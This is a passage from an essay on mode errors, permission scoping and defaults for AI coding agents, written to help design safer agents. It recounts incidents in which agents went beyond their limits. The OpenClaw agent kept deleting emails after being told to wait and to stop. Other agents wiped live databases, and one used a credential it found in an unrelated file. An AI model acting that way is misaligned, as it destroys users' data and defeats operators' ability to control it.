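Pilots also sometimes entered a new target, such as an altitude, without switching on the mode that would act on it. Five of the six trainees did this at least once, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots. The buttons for the modes they most often forgot were on a different panel from the keyboard where they typed the target. Sarter and Woods suggest that the pilots were treating the system like a colleague, who would know to aim for a new target. A user could make the same error by adding a rule to an agent's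 settings file when the running session won't reread the file until it restarts.

### When the mode changes without a command

Early research on mode errors dealt with devices like text editors, which changed mode only when the user told them to. Sarter and Woods argued that this focus was too narrow for automated systems. An aircraft's flight system also changes mode when the aircraft reaches a preset altitude or needs to be kept within safe limits. These indirect mode changes make a second kind of error possible. Mode errors in an editor require the user to do something wrong, but a person using an automated system can also fail to step in because they believe it is still in its earlier mode.

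Their main example is the crash of an Airbus A320 at Bangalore in 1990. The crew put the aircraft into OPEN DESCENT mode without realising it. In this mode the engines idle, the aircraft keeps its speed by descending, and the automation ignores any altitude limits the crew has programmed. There were at least three ways to enter the mode. The pilot seems to have entered it by selecting a lower altitude while the aircraft was within 200 feet of the previous target. A moment earlier, the same turn of the knob would not have triggered the mode. The crew discovered the mode 10 seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines idling.

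An agent's state can change without a direct command from the operator. When a long conversation fills the agent's working memory, the software replaces the older part with a summary. The agent may move to another folder to run a test and stay there. An administrator may change a policy during a session, or an update may change the mode in which sessions start. After any of these changes, the same instruction may have a different effect than it had before.

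Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, found that automation surprises are most likely when the system acts without an immediately preceding command, its users have gaps in their understanding of it, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. A long agent run can easily meet all three conditions. In most of their cases, crews noticed the problem when the aircraft did something odd, such as flying through the altitude where it should have levelled off, rather than from the displays. Similarly, an agent's operator may discover a problem only after noticing that files are missing.

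An incident with a car suggests that better training cannot always prevent mode errors. Andre and Degani (1997), in *Do You Know What Mode You're In?*, describe how Degani set the cruise control to 40 mph on a slow, rainy highway. When the traffic sped up, he pressed the accelerator and drove at about 60 mph for some ten miles. By his exit, he had forgotten that the cruise control was on, and he took his foot off the pedal to coast down the ramp. When the car slowed to just below 40 mph, the cruise control took over and sped it into a normally busy intersection, which luckily was empty.

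The controls looked the same whether the cruise control was only switched on or was waiting to resume at 40 mph, so even a driver who understood the system perfectly could not tell from the dashboard what would happen next. Andre and Degani therefore propose that users should be able to identify the state from the display alone, without remembering past actions.

Designers can apply this test to an agent by showing a screenshot of a session to someone who knows the product thoroughly but has not seen the rest of the session, and asking what will happen if the operator presses Enter. Claude Code's plan mode would fail in one respect, because two sessions that both show "plan mode on" can treat edits differently.

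### Feeling the mode and seeing it

The obvious remedy is a clearer mode indicator. In *The Prevention of Mode Errors Through Sensory Feedback*, Sellen, Kurtenbach and Buxton (1992) tested how much this helps, using a simplified version of vi, a text editor notorious for mode errors. It had one mode for moving around the text and another for inserting words. Twelve experts and twelve novices had to insert a string of letters after every capitalised word. Every few seconds, a second computer beeped and made them click on a number, so they had to keep returning to the editor and working out which mode it was in.

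Each person tried four versions. In two of them they switched modes with keys, and in the other two they held down a foot pedal while inserting text. For each method, the screen stayed white in one version and turned dark pink during insert mode in the other.

The pedal and the pink screen both reduced mode errors, but the pedal reduced them more. The switching method explained 15.6% of the variance in error counts, and the colour explained 4.8%. These figures count unnecessary presses of the Escape key as errors. Under a stricter criterion, they were 11.0% and 4.1%. The pedal also helped people resume work faster after an interruption, but the colour did not. Experts who used the pedal got no further benefit from the pink screen.

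Sellen and colleagues acknowledge that the size of each effect depends partly on the versions they chose to test. A flashing screen, for example, might have worked better than a pink one. But turning the whole screen pink is a much stronger signal than most software gives, and a small grey label at the bottom of a terminal would probably prevent fewer errors.

To check whether the pedal had helped only because it used an idle foot, Sellen and colleagues ran a second experiment with 15 experts. They added a latching pedal, which a person pressed once to enter insert mode and again to leave it. Under the stricter criterion, the latching pedal produced about as many errors as the keyboard, and the held pedal produced significantly fewer than either. Under the liberal criterion, the latching pedal did better than the keyboard, but not better than the held pedal. The benefit therefore came from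 having to hold the pedal down to stay in insert mode. The Shift key, which must be held down, differs from Caps Lock in the same way.

Sound can also signal the mode. Sellen and colleagues cite a 1986 experiment in which Andrew Monk cut mode errors by a third by having each keystroke make a sound that depended on the mode. They point out that the sound comes only after the person has acted. That is good enough in an editor, where one wrong character does little harm. With an agent, the keystroke that matters is the Enter that sends the instruction, and a warning sound at that point may come too late. A signal that is present before the person presses Enter would be safer.

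In vi, Escape only beeps if the editor is already in command mode, so experts pressed it whenever they were unsure of the mode. They could not do this with the latching pedal, because an extra press would have switched the mode. An agent should have a key that works like Escape, always switching it to the most cautious mode and doing nothing if it is already there. If the key cycled through the modes or sometimes approved a plan, an operator who pressed it just to make sure could change the mode or approve a plan by accident.

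### Removing a mode

The most thorough way to prevent mode errors is to remove the mode. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes an example in OpenDev, an open-source coding agent. The first version had a plan mode much like those in commercial products. The agent had one tool to enter it, one to leave it, and two to create and edit the plan. But the agent sometimes failed to leave plan mode, which left the whole system stuck in read-only until a person intervened.

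Bui replaced this arrangement with a planning subagent. When a task needs a plan, the main agent starts the subagent, which can read and search the code but has no tools for editing it. The subagent writes a plan that covers the goal, the files to change, the steps and the risks, and then finishes. The main agent shows the plan to the user, who approves it or asks for changes. The main agent never changes mode, so it can't get stuck in one.

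The old design blocked editing in plan mode with a check that depended on the current mode. In the new design, the planner can never edit files, so there is no editing to block, and an operator can't be wrong about whether the planner may edit.

This is one developer's experience rather than a trial, and the agent, not an operator, made the original error. OpenDev also still has modes after the change. The user chooses between manual, semi-automatic and automatic approval, and can save permissions that persist. The program also infers from the wording whether to plan first, checking for requests to "design" or "architect" a change. Two users who want the same change could therefore get different results, one a plan and the other an immediate edit, because they used different verbs.

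Sellen and colleagues doubted that modes could ever disappear entirely, since even selecting an icon changes what typing does. The same is true of agents, because most operators need both a test system and a live one, and many need more than one account. But a designer can often replace a mode with separate things that each have fixed abilities, as Bui did. For example, a company could run one agent that can reach only the test system and another that can reach only the live one. The operator can still choose the wrong agent, so this turns a mode error into a description error. The change helps only if the two agents look and behave differently enough to tell apart.

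### Showing the mode and announcing changes

The interface should show the remaining modes where the operator acts, which for most agents is the line where they type. If that line begins with "LIVE, shop database, approvals off", the operator has a chance of reading it before pressing Enter. A busy operator may not look at a label in the corner of the window. Colour can help to distinguish two sessions at the edge of vision, but it should not be the only difference, because the effect of the pink screen was modest.

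Another approach works like the Shift key. The operator adds the word "live" to each instruction that needs to change the live system, instead of switching the whole session into a state that allows such changes. The permission covers only that instruction. This suits what Sellen and colleagues call temporary tasks, where someone briefly leaves the main job. An engineer who works on the live system all day would find it tiresome, and after a week would probably type "live" without thinking.

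Interfaces should announce indirect mode changes and state what is different for the operator, who has no reason to check a label they didn't change. For example, "Conversation condensed; your instruction to ask before deleting is no longer in force" lets the operator know what to do next, whereas "Conversation condensed" alone is accurate but means nothing to most people. To produce the more specific message, the software must keep a separate list of standing instructions and check which ones are still in the summary, because an agent working from the summary alone cannot report what the summary left out.

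Too many announcements would defeat the purpose. Sarter and Woods make a similar objection to systems that check users' actions for errors. Unless such a system can infer what the user intends, it has to question almost everything and will interrupt at the wrong times. A reasonable rule is to interrupt only when a change removes a protection or makes the operator's next instruction act on something else. Other changes can go into a short history that the operator sees on returning to the session. Sarter and Woods suggested similar history displays for cockpits, but noted that researchers had barely begun to study how to support mode awareness.

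### Permissions that expire

The pedal experiments suggest that people should have to actively maintain a risky mode, but it is less clear how this could work for an agent that runs for hours. In the experiments, the person holding down the pedal also typed every letter, so they could feel which mode they were in as they typed. An operator who starts a four-hour job and goes to lunch cannot hold down a pedal, and if the agent required one, somebody would soon wedge it down. Sellen and colleagues recommended the technique for frequent but short tasks, partly because holding a pedal for a long time is tiring.

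The held pedal also returned the editor to its normal mode when the person stopped pressing, so nobody had to remember to switch back. A long-running agent can do the same with permissions that expire, though the return to normal is slower.

In the earlier example, an engineer turns off approvals for a tedious installation and then takes a phone call. If the installation runs from 9:00 to 9:10 and the engineer works until 17:00, a permission with no expiry gives the agent nearly eight hours of unintended, unchecked access. A 30-minute limit starting at 9:00 reduces this to 20 minutes, and a permission that ends with the installation eliminates it.

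Time is therefore a rather crude measure of when a permission should end. Wang and colleagues describe authority that remains available after the conditions for granting it have changed, and argue that users need it to expire or be reviewed when the agent enters a new context. In the outage involving Amazon's Kiro, the agent had inherited an engineer's elevated access when it received a bug to fix, which let it bypass a rule that two people must approve changes to the live system. A time limit would not necessarily have helped, because the access was wrong for the task from the start. An elevated permission should probably end when the task ends or when the agent moves to another account or environment, with a time limit as a backstop.

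Expiry is itself an indirect mode change, and it may come at a bad moment, such as halfway through moving a database. The agent should be able to finish a step that is unsafe to interrupt, then continue with whatever the ordinary mode allows and leave the rest for the operator. Asking for enough time at the start also helps. If the operator expects a job to take four hours, a four-hour permission for that job alone is better than eight half-hour ones, because by the third renewal the operator will be approving out of habit.

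Neither Sellen and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues tested expiring permissions. The case for them rests on the idea that a forgotten permission should fail towards safety, which seems sound, and on an analogy with a pedal, which holds only in part. Expiry limits how long an operator can be wrong about the agent's mode, but it doesn't help them see which mode the agent is in.

### The OpenClaw inbox

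OpenClaw is an agent that runs on the user's computer and takes instructions through chat apps. Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, had used it to manage a small test inbox. TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions, wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026) reports that it performed well for weeks. In February 2026 she also connected it to her main inbox. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and added, "don't action until I tell you to".

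The agent started deleting emails. Willison (2026) quotes Yue's posts about the episode and describes her screenshot of the chat. One of the agent's commands included a note that it would "trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15", except for messages on a keep list. At 6:00 pm Yue asked what was going on. Over the next three minutes she sent "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent carried on, with a note about looping until everything old was gone. Yue could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it and killed the process. By then it had deleted more than 200 emails.

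Yue's stop messages failed because the program did not recognize them as commands. OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases* shows that, before the change, a chat message halted the agent only if the entire message was "/stop", "stop", "esc", "abort", "wait", "exit" or "interrupt". The program treated Yue's messages as ordinary conversation, so they presumably waited while the agent worked. Sending only the word "stop" should have halted the run.

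The chat box thus had two modes, one for commands to the program and one for messages to the agent. A message's wording determined which mode applied, with no indication to the user. Yue wrote exactly what she meant, so her messages were not slips. She had a reasonable but wrong belief about what the box would do with them.

The fix added "stop openclaw" and "stop don't do anything", the words of two of her messages, and made the program ignore trailing exclamation marks. It still left out "do not do that". Version 2026.2.24 added that phrase and stop words in other languages, according to release notes that OpenClaw (2026) published within days of the incident. The message must still match a phrase exactly, because "stop the newsletter from reaching my inbox" is a normal request and should not halt the agent. But exact matching also means that somebody will eventually type a plea that is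 not on the list. OpenClaw's browser interface already had a Stop button, which avoids this problem.

It is harder to establish whether the agent had really lost the instruction to ask first. Yue says the main inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, the condensing of a long conversation, and that the summary left out her instruction. This fits the circumstances well, because the test inbox was small and the agent could have followed the rule there for weeks without compaction putting it at risk.

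Other evidence makes the cause less certain. CoClaw's *Summer Yue and the Inbox Deletion That Made Approval Feel Fragile*, an unsigned review of the public record, found no session logs and no post-mortem from the developers. It adds that Yue had encouraged the agent to be proactive, so that request might have outweighed her other instruction. Particle.news' *Meta AI Safety Director Says OpenClaw Agent Deleted Hundreds of Emails* mentions screenshots in which the agent acknowledged breaking her instruction and apologised. The instruction could have been available to the agent all along, but the agent could equally have found it in a saved record afterwards, or simply agreed with Yue's complaint.

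The instruction had clearly stopped controlling what the agent did. Compaction is the most likely reason, but that explanation is Yue's own. The AI-generated summary in the OECD incident monitor's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) gives a different impression, stating that the agent ignored her commands. An agent that ignores a rule it still has needs better training or firmer control, while one that has lost the rule needs it stored somewhere safer.

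If Yue is right, this was an indirect mode change. The "only suggest" mode existed only in the conversation, and nothing in the interface showed when it was on or when it had ended. Bui's OpenDev counters a milder form of the problem, in which instructions lose their influence during long sessions, by inserting reminders when the agent makes a decision. A reminder before each deletion might have saved Yue's emails, but it would still have been a request, and Wang and colleagues point out that an agent weighs a prohibition in a prompt against its other instructions. For an inbox where the agent was only supposed to make suggestions, a connection that could read mail but had no command for deleting it would have been safer.

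## Limiting what a slip can reach

A read-only connection would have protected Summer Yue's emails even if she had never noticed that her instruction no longer held. Many other safeguards work only if an operator or an automatic checker detects a problem. A database that rejects the agent's key blocks the attempt regardless of what the operator meant, and whether the attempt came from a slip, a mistake, a habitual approval or overreach.

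Security engineers call the principle behind this least privilege. In Saltzer and Schroeder's classic definition, which *SkillScope* (2026) applies to agents, a program should run with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". This is harder with an agent than with an ordinary program because, as *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) points out, an agent can take on many different jobs, and no developer is there to work out what each one needs. The user has to do it instead, and may know nothing about security.

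The limits have to be set in the agent's credentials (the keys, passwords and tokens that other systems check), because agents don't reliably restrain themselves. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, gave eleven models 544 simulated tasks. Each task came with three narrow tools and three broader ones, and any of the six could do the job. Six of the models used a broader tool in more than 30% of tasks. GPT-5.2 did so in fewer than 10%, mostly after narrow tools had failed. In 5 tasks it chose a broader tool immediately, in 13 it did so after one narrow tool had failed, and in 35 after two had failed. The failures were temporary faults, such as connection errors, unrelated to permissions. Instructions to prefer narrow tools helped less once tools began to fail.

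### Separate credentials for test and live systems

According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026), a coding agent emptied the live database of a developer's personal web project on 28 July 2026. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that the developer had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the database and let it run commands and repair the database's structure by itself.

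The agent was using Prisma, a tool that plans changes to databases. To plan a change, older versions of Prisma replayed the earlier changes in a disposable "shadow" database, which they wiped at the start of every run without requesting confirmation. The agent ran the "migrate diff" command and gave the live database's address as the shadow database's address. Prisma wiped all 22 tables and began rebuilding them from an outdated set of changes. The project lost its users, its reviews and almost 130 catalogue entries, although the developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

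The agent's error resembles a description error, since the agent put a valid address in the wrong field. An approval prompt might not have helped, because "diff" sounds like a command that only compares things. An agent with only a test database's key could have made the same error without destroying anything that mattered. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, explains that Prisma's new version needs no shadow database, but admits that no tool can stop a process with the live keys from using them directly.

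Separate credentials also fail if the agent can find ones it wasn't given. In April 2026, an agent was working in the test environment of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms, when its credentials didn't match. It searched for another token and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS's founder had created that token to manage web domains and didn't know it could also delete live storage. The agent used it to delete the live database's storage volume. Crane recounts in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent later said it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment.

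Separate credentials limit the damage from slips made in a test session, such as typing "production" for "staging". They would not have protected the test_accounts table in the opening case, because that operator was typing into a session that was supposed to reach the live system. Maintaining them means issuing, renewing and withdrawing a second set of keys, and regularly searching the test machine for live keys left there.

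### Access for one task at a time

A narrower approach gives the agent only what the current task needs. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, use the example of a coding assistant connected to GitHub, where programmers store their code. One common kind of access token gives the assistant about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository the user can access. Summarising the open issues in one repository takes two read-only tools. But the next task may be to fix that repository's code, which a token permanently limited to those two tools would not allow.

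*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) tested whether software could make this choice, using 15 permissions weighted by risk and tasks from an invented company with six departments. The weighted total fell by 27.9% when each department was limited to the permissions its role might need. Adding a small language model that read each task and predicted which permissions it required increased the reduction to 84.4%.

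The second figure slightly overstates the system's performance, because it counts permissions that the model removed wrongly. Of the 100 test tasks, 21 lacked at least one permission they needed. Noyan had decided beforehand that a usable system should keep this share below 10%. Claude Haiku 4.5, given a few examples, reduced it to 11% but granted more permissions that the tasks didn't need.

Per-task access keeps a slip from affecting anything outside the task. An agent with permission only to summarise issues can't publish prices, even if the operator forgot to tell it not to. Per-task access does little about a slip in the task description itself, because the description determines the access. If an operator names the wrong folder, the system will grant access to it. This approach also takes a lot of ongoing work, since a person or a model has to decide what each task needs and deal with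 the cases where that decision was wrong.

### The Cost Explorer interruption

Many organisations instead let an agent use whatever access its operator has. This can lead to outages like the one involving Amazon's Kiro agent.

The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a *Financial Times* report based on four people familiar with the case. In mid-December 2025, engineers at AWS, Amazon's cloud division, let the AI coding tool Kiro change a system that customers used. Kiro chose to delete the environment and rebuild it, and the interruption lasted 13 hours. AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of their operators and gave them the same permissions. The engineers did not need a second person's approval, which such changes would normally require. The newspaper also reported a second incident, involving another Amazon tool.

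Amazon rejected this account the next day. It blamed "user error", specifically a misconfigured role (a named set of permissions), and said any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. The interruption affected one service, AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions. Amazon said it had received no customer inquiries about the interruption, and called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* adds that Amazon considered an AI tool's involvement a coincidence, and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default.

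Amazon did not say in its post how long the interruption lasted or what Kiro did, so it did not answer the most striking part of the newspaper's story. Still, the dispute is mostly about blame. Amazon told the *Financial Times* that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", and the newspaper's sources said the agent had the engineer's permissions. Under either account, the agent could do more than anyone had planned.

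Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have deleted the same environment, which is a reason to narrow the role. The agent's choice may still have mattered, because an engineer fixing the same fault might well have tried something less drastic first. The term "user error" is also too broad to identify what went wrong. Whoever set up the role could have ticked the wrong box, forgotten to remove a temporary permission, or believed that the engineer needed that access.

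AWS afterwards made peer review mandatory for access to live systems and added staff training. A reviewer may spot a role that is too broad, which would help whichever account of the incident is correct. But each review takes a colleague's time, and a reviewer who sees dozens of requests a week can approve them out of habit as easily as an operator can.

### Read-only access and isolated execution

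An agent can often start with read-only access. The operator reads what it proposes and then grants write access for the part that needs it. While access is read-only, a slip can't cause harm by deleting, overwriting or sending anything. A read-only key would have prevented the July 2026 wipe, because it can't empty a table.

Read-only access does not prevent disclosure. If an engineer points the agent at a customer export instead of a sample file, the agent can read the customer data, and it can leak that data if it has a way to send information out. For this reason, Parkinson and colleagues would forbid combining some kinds of access that are acceptable separately, such as private data, untrusted text and an outside channel in one session. Read-only access adds little work, usually a second key and a pause before the first change, but some jobs need to write from the first step.

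Isolated execution lets the agent change things freely, but only inside a separate machine or container that holds copies. A folder labelled "test" does not provide this isolation. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes an agent that was rebuilding a test environment in 2026. The environment contained junctions, which are links that look like ordinary folders but lead elsewhere on the disk. The agent followed them into the live working files and deleted about 48,000 in under two minutes. Separate passwords would probably not have helped, since the test and live files were on the same computer, presumably under one user account. If the agent had run on a machine without the live files, it could not have reached them through the junctions.

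When work is done in an isolated copy, slips such as a wrong command, a wrong folder or a forgotten "don't publish yet" don't affect the live system until somebody copies the results across. The slip can then take effect, perhaps in a change that looks finished and tested. Copies also go out of date, and a copy of a live database may contain customers' data, which then needs protecting in two places.

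### Deletion protection that the agent cannot switch off

Some resources are worth protecting even from an agent that has good reason to change them. With deletion protection, the service blocks deletion of a database or storage volume until somebody turns the protection off. If the agent's key can change that setting, the protection is little more than an extra step. Madden describes older database tools whose error messages named the option that overrides the warning, and agents then used that option. In one such case, an agent handling a request about a single field deleted 87 tables.

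The protection also has to cover every route to the data. Railway, which hosted the PocketOS database, kept volumes for 48 hours after a customer deleted them through its website. The agent sent its command through Railway's API, which deleted volumes immediately. Abdelwahab reports in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that Railway has since extended the delay to the API and recovered the data.

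Deletion protection stops an operator or agent from deleting an entire database by mistake. It would probably not have stopped the July 2026 wipe, which emptied the tables but left the database in place. It also doesn't prevent overwritten files or misdirected emails. It makes legitimate deletions more work, and old resources that nobody removes add to the bill.

### Warnings and limits at Citigroup

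A refund agent has to be able to make payments, and a mailing agent has to be able to send messages, but limits on the number, value or recipients of those payments and messages can keep a slip small. Financial firms have used such limits for years, and a trading error at Citigroup's London subsidiary allows an unusually direct comparison between limits and warnings.

On 2 May 2022, a trader meant to sell a basket of European shares worth US$58 million. The order screen had one field for the basket's value and another for the number of units of a share index. At 08:54 the trader typed 58 million in the units field, which created a basket of 349 stocks worth US$444 billion, more than 7,600 times the intended amount. This was a description error, like dialling an airspeed with the heading knob.

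The trader did check the order, and the *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) explains why the check failed. The trader looked at a field that normally displays the basket's value, but a data feed was down, so the program multiplied 58 million by a default price of −1. The field showed −58,000,000, which the trader took for the expected figure. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total.

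At 08:56 a pop-up listed 711 warnings, 18 of which were visible without scrolling. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), 65 were hard blocks, which a trader cannot override. The trader overrode the rest, which were soft blocks, without reading the whole list.

| Control | Could the trader dismiss it? | Effect on the basket |
|---|---|---|
| Soft blocks, such as US$100 million for a basket | Yes | None |
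| Hard blocks of US$2 billion or 200 million shares for each stock | No | Cancelled 58 orders worth US$248 billion |
| Final confirmation showing about US$196 billion | Yes | None |
| Automatic suspensions once trading began | No, but a monitoring desk could release them | Suspended 242 orders worth US$163 billion |
| Hard block on the whole basket | No | Missing in London |

The trading system also rejected seven orders because of missing data and closed markets. The remaining orders began to execute at 08:56:40, in small slices scheduled over the day. The system sent 284 alerts about oversized orders to another desk, which was covering for absent colleagues and did not escalate the alerts. At 09:07 the trader noticed a strange figure in a risk report and, after several attempts, cancelled everything at 09:10:30. By then the firm had sold US$1.4 billion of shares. It lost US$48 million,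 and the two regulators fined it about £61.6 million.

The warnings were badly designed. The one about the basket's total was at the bottom of the list and showed that the value could not be found. So the case doesn't prove that a well-designed warning would have failed too. But the final confirmation showed a correct and enormous figure, and the trader clicked "OK". The hard blocks removed more than half of the basket before the trader realised anything was wrong.

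Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on whole baskets since 2013, and the FCA concluded that the same block in London would have cancelled every order. Eleven days after the error, London added a block set at US$4 billion, which is still about 69 times what the trader meant to sell. One extra zero would have made the basket US$580 million, and the block would have let it through. A limit stops the largest slips but lets ordinary ones through, and it lets fewer through the closer it is set to normal use.

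Limits also need regular review. One of the automatic suspensions stopped trading in a stock once its price moved by a set percentage. Staff raised the threshold from 5% to 15% during the market turbulence of March 2020, and nobody reviewed it again until after the error.

### When tight scope leads to broad access

An operator whose agent keeps running into refusals may grant it every permission to make them stop. Parkinson and colleagues expect users to approve broad increases in access for this reason. If 21% of tasks lack a permission, as in Noyan's results, an operator who sets 50 tasks a day will meet about ten refusals, while one whose agent has every permission will meet none.

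That is a serious problem for a scope that blocks ordinary work, but plenty of broad access has another cause. Parkinson and colleagues cite an analysis of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows, 99.8% of which had more permissions than they needed. Such excess access mostly persists because nobody uses it, so nobody notices it. The PocketOS token's broad access was not a reaction to tight limits either. Abdelwahab says that Railway offered tokens restricted to one project or environment, but concedes that its token page didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest path led to the broadest token. Crane maintains that Railway's tokens had no useful restrictions at all. The narrower tokens that Abdelwahab lists mainly restrict where a token works, while Crane also wanted to restrict what it could do.

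The objection therefore holds mainly where a scope often blocks routine tasks and the quickest remedy is to grant everything. A designer can reduce the refusals by basing the first scope on a few weeks of real tasks. The designer can also offer only the missing permission, for the current task, in a way that is at least as quick as granting everything. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends judging such systems by wrongful refusals and the burden on users, as well as by the attacks they prevent.

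Somebody other than the operator should decide on permanent changes to a limit. At Citigroup, traders on a different system changed a maximum order value about 985 times in 14 months without getting approval, which they didn't know they needed. Only 31 of those changes raised the value, so the traders weren't generally trying to escape the limit. But a limit that users can change at will won't reliably stop their slips. Parkinson and colleagues propose that repeated legitimate requests should prompt the owner to consider a wider permanent scope, but they have not yet tested the idea.

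### A scope for a refund agent

Suppose the small online shop from the earlier list of slips uses an agent to refund customers. On a normal day the shop makes about 40 refunds averaging £30, or £1,200 in all, and hardly any exceed £150. The agent's scope might look like this.

| Part of the scope | Setting | Slip it contains | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials | Separate agents for the payment company's test and live systems, each with its own key | A practice refund that names a live order | A practice refund typed into the live agent's window |
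| Reading | One customer's orders at a time, without card numbers | A request for the whole customer list | The wrong customer's order |
| Actions | Refund an order and write to its buyer | "Delete the account" for "cancel the order" | A refund that should have been an exchange |
| Recipient | Only the card or account that paid | A mistyped bank account | A refund to the wrong buyer |
| Single refund | No more than the buyer paid, less earlier refunds, up to £150 | £1,500 for £15.00 | £51 for £15 on a £60 order |
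| Daily total | 80 refunds or £2,500, across all sessions | A refund to a whole group of buyers | The first £2,500 |
| Changes to the limits | The finance manager, from a separate account, until midnight | An operator who raises a limit by habit | The manager's own slips |

The daily total matters most if the operator types "refund everyone who bought the blue kettle" and leaves out "and sent it back". If 300 people bought the kettle at £45, the refunds would cost £13,500. Each refund is within the limit for a single refund, just as hundreds of Citigroup's orders were within the limit for a single stock. With the daily total, the agent stops after 55 refunds, or £2,475, if there were no others that day. The total has to cover all sessions, because otherwise it would reset to zero when the operator opened a new window to find out why the agent stopped.

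A genuine product recall would hit the same limit. The manager can then approve a larger sum for that product for the day, which takes a few minutes and leaves the ordinary limit unchanged the next morning. If the shop needs such an exception most weeks, the limit is too low and the manager should raise it before the staff find a way round it. None of these settings will stop a refund on the wrong order when an operator types 1047 instead of 1074, because the buyer is real and the amount is normal.

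## Choosing defaults

An operator who types 1047 instead of 1074 can spot the wrong number when rereading the instruction, but a forgotten phrase is harder to notice because there is nothing wrong in the text. When the operator leaves out a value, the agent uses a default, so the choice of default determines the effect of the omission.

Suppose the small online shop also uses an agent to update its product pages. Of 200 updates a month, the operator wants 190 published at once and 10 held back. The operator has to remember to say "don't publish yet" 10 times if the agent publishes by default, or "publish" 190 times if it saves drafts. Someone who forgets 2% of the time would cause 0.2 premature updates a month under the first default and 3.8 late ones under the second. Saving drafts is better only if a premature update does more than 19 times as much harm as a late one.

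But people probably forget a rare exception more often than a routine word. If the operator forgets 10% of the exceptions, one update a month will be premature, and the threshold falls to 3.8 times. Leaked prices would easily exceed that threshold but a corrected spelling would not, so the shop might want a different default for each.

### How strongly people keep to defaults

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 results covering 73,675 people. Each result compared people who had to opt in to something with people who had to opt out. On average, making an option the default raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83), or about 27 percentage points for yes-or-no choices.

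The results varied widely. Forty-six were clearly positive, ten showed no clear effect, and in two the default clearly backfired. Sampling error accounted for only about 2% of the variation. Defaults worked better for consumer choices and worse for environmental ones. They also worked better when people saw them as a recommendation or as the status quo. These factors still left most of the variation unexplained. *The Limits of Defaults* (2021) cites cases where defaults failed in vaccination, organ donation and financial decisions.

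Published studies may also overstate the effect of defaults. Jachimowicz and colleagues found no sign of this, and their correction for missing studies raised the average to 0.80, though they advise caution. The evidence is weaker for nudges, the broader category of small changes to how choices are presented. The newsletter Regression to the Meat cites a comparison by DellaVigna and Linos, in which the average effect was 8.7 percentage points in academic studies but 1.4 when government units ran the nudges. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) describes two reanalyses that cut an average nudge effect of 0.43 standard deviations to roughly zero. It objects that any single average obscures the difference between nudges that work and nudges that don't. Either way, a designer shouldn't count on a 27-point effect from a particular default setting.

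These findings apply only partly to expert software users. The size of the default effect hardly matters for lapses, because an operator who forgets a setting always gets the default. It matters when operators think about the setting and could change it, but in that case keeping the default may take more effort than changing it. Employees stay in a pension scheme unless they fill in a form to leave. When an agent asks before each action, however, an operator who keeps that default must press a key for every request, and can end the requests by pressing "don't ask again" once. Jachimowicz and colleagues note that their studies did not seem to vary the effort of switching systematically, so the results provide little evidence about defaults that are tiring to keep.

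### Six values that operators leave out

A new session should start with its checks on, whatever *permission mode* the last one used. An engineer who turned approvals off for an installation then gets them back the next day, even if the permission had no expiry time. A downloaded project should not be able to turn the checks off either. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code ignores a project settings file that selects bypass mode and starts in Manual instead. Starting with checks on is wrong for an overnight job on a disposable machine that holds no live keys, because an approval request at 1 am would only stop the work, and the isolation already limits the damage.

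If the operator doesn't name a target environment, the agent should use the test copy. This default causes problems during an outage if an engineer types "restart the payment service" and the agent restarts the copy and reports success while the shop stays offline. Starting the report with the name of the environment would reveal the error quickly. Where people work on the test copy and the live system equally often, it may be better to have no default and make them choose. Jachimowicz and colleagues excluded studies that compared defaults only with a forced choice, so their average effect doesn't help with that decision.

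Changes that affect many items, or that nobody can undo, should start as a *dry run*, in which the agent lists what it would do. Claude Code's plan mode is similar, and a team can make it the default for a project. People seem to engage with plans. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of them, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, although some plan rejections presumably concern the design rather than an error. A dry run is the wrong default for a nightly backup, because an operator who forgets to switch to a real run will receive a list of files every morning but have no backup.

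If the operator names no recipients, the result should go only to the operator. According to Anthropic's release notes, scheduled runs in Claude Code have been able since October to publish a new page without asking for approval, provided that only its owner can see it. They still ask if the page needs any other access. This default fails when a fraud alert goes only to an operator who is on holiday, so alerts need a named deputy from the start.

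A default can also be an assumption about who will see something. Claude Code's automatic checker treats a repository as private unless its host and name, or something earlier in the conversation, indicate otherwise. Under Anthropic's configuration guide, a private repository is an acceptable place for confidential material, though not for passwords or personal data. Defaulting to private avoids needless refusals, but an operator who forgets to mention that a repository is public may get less protection.

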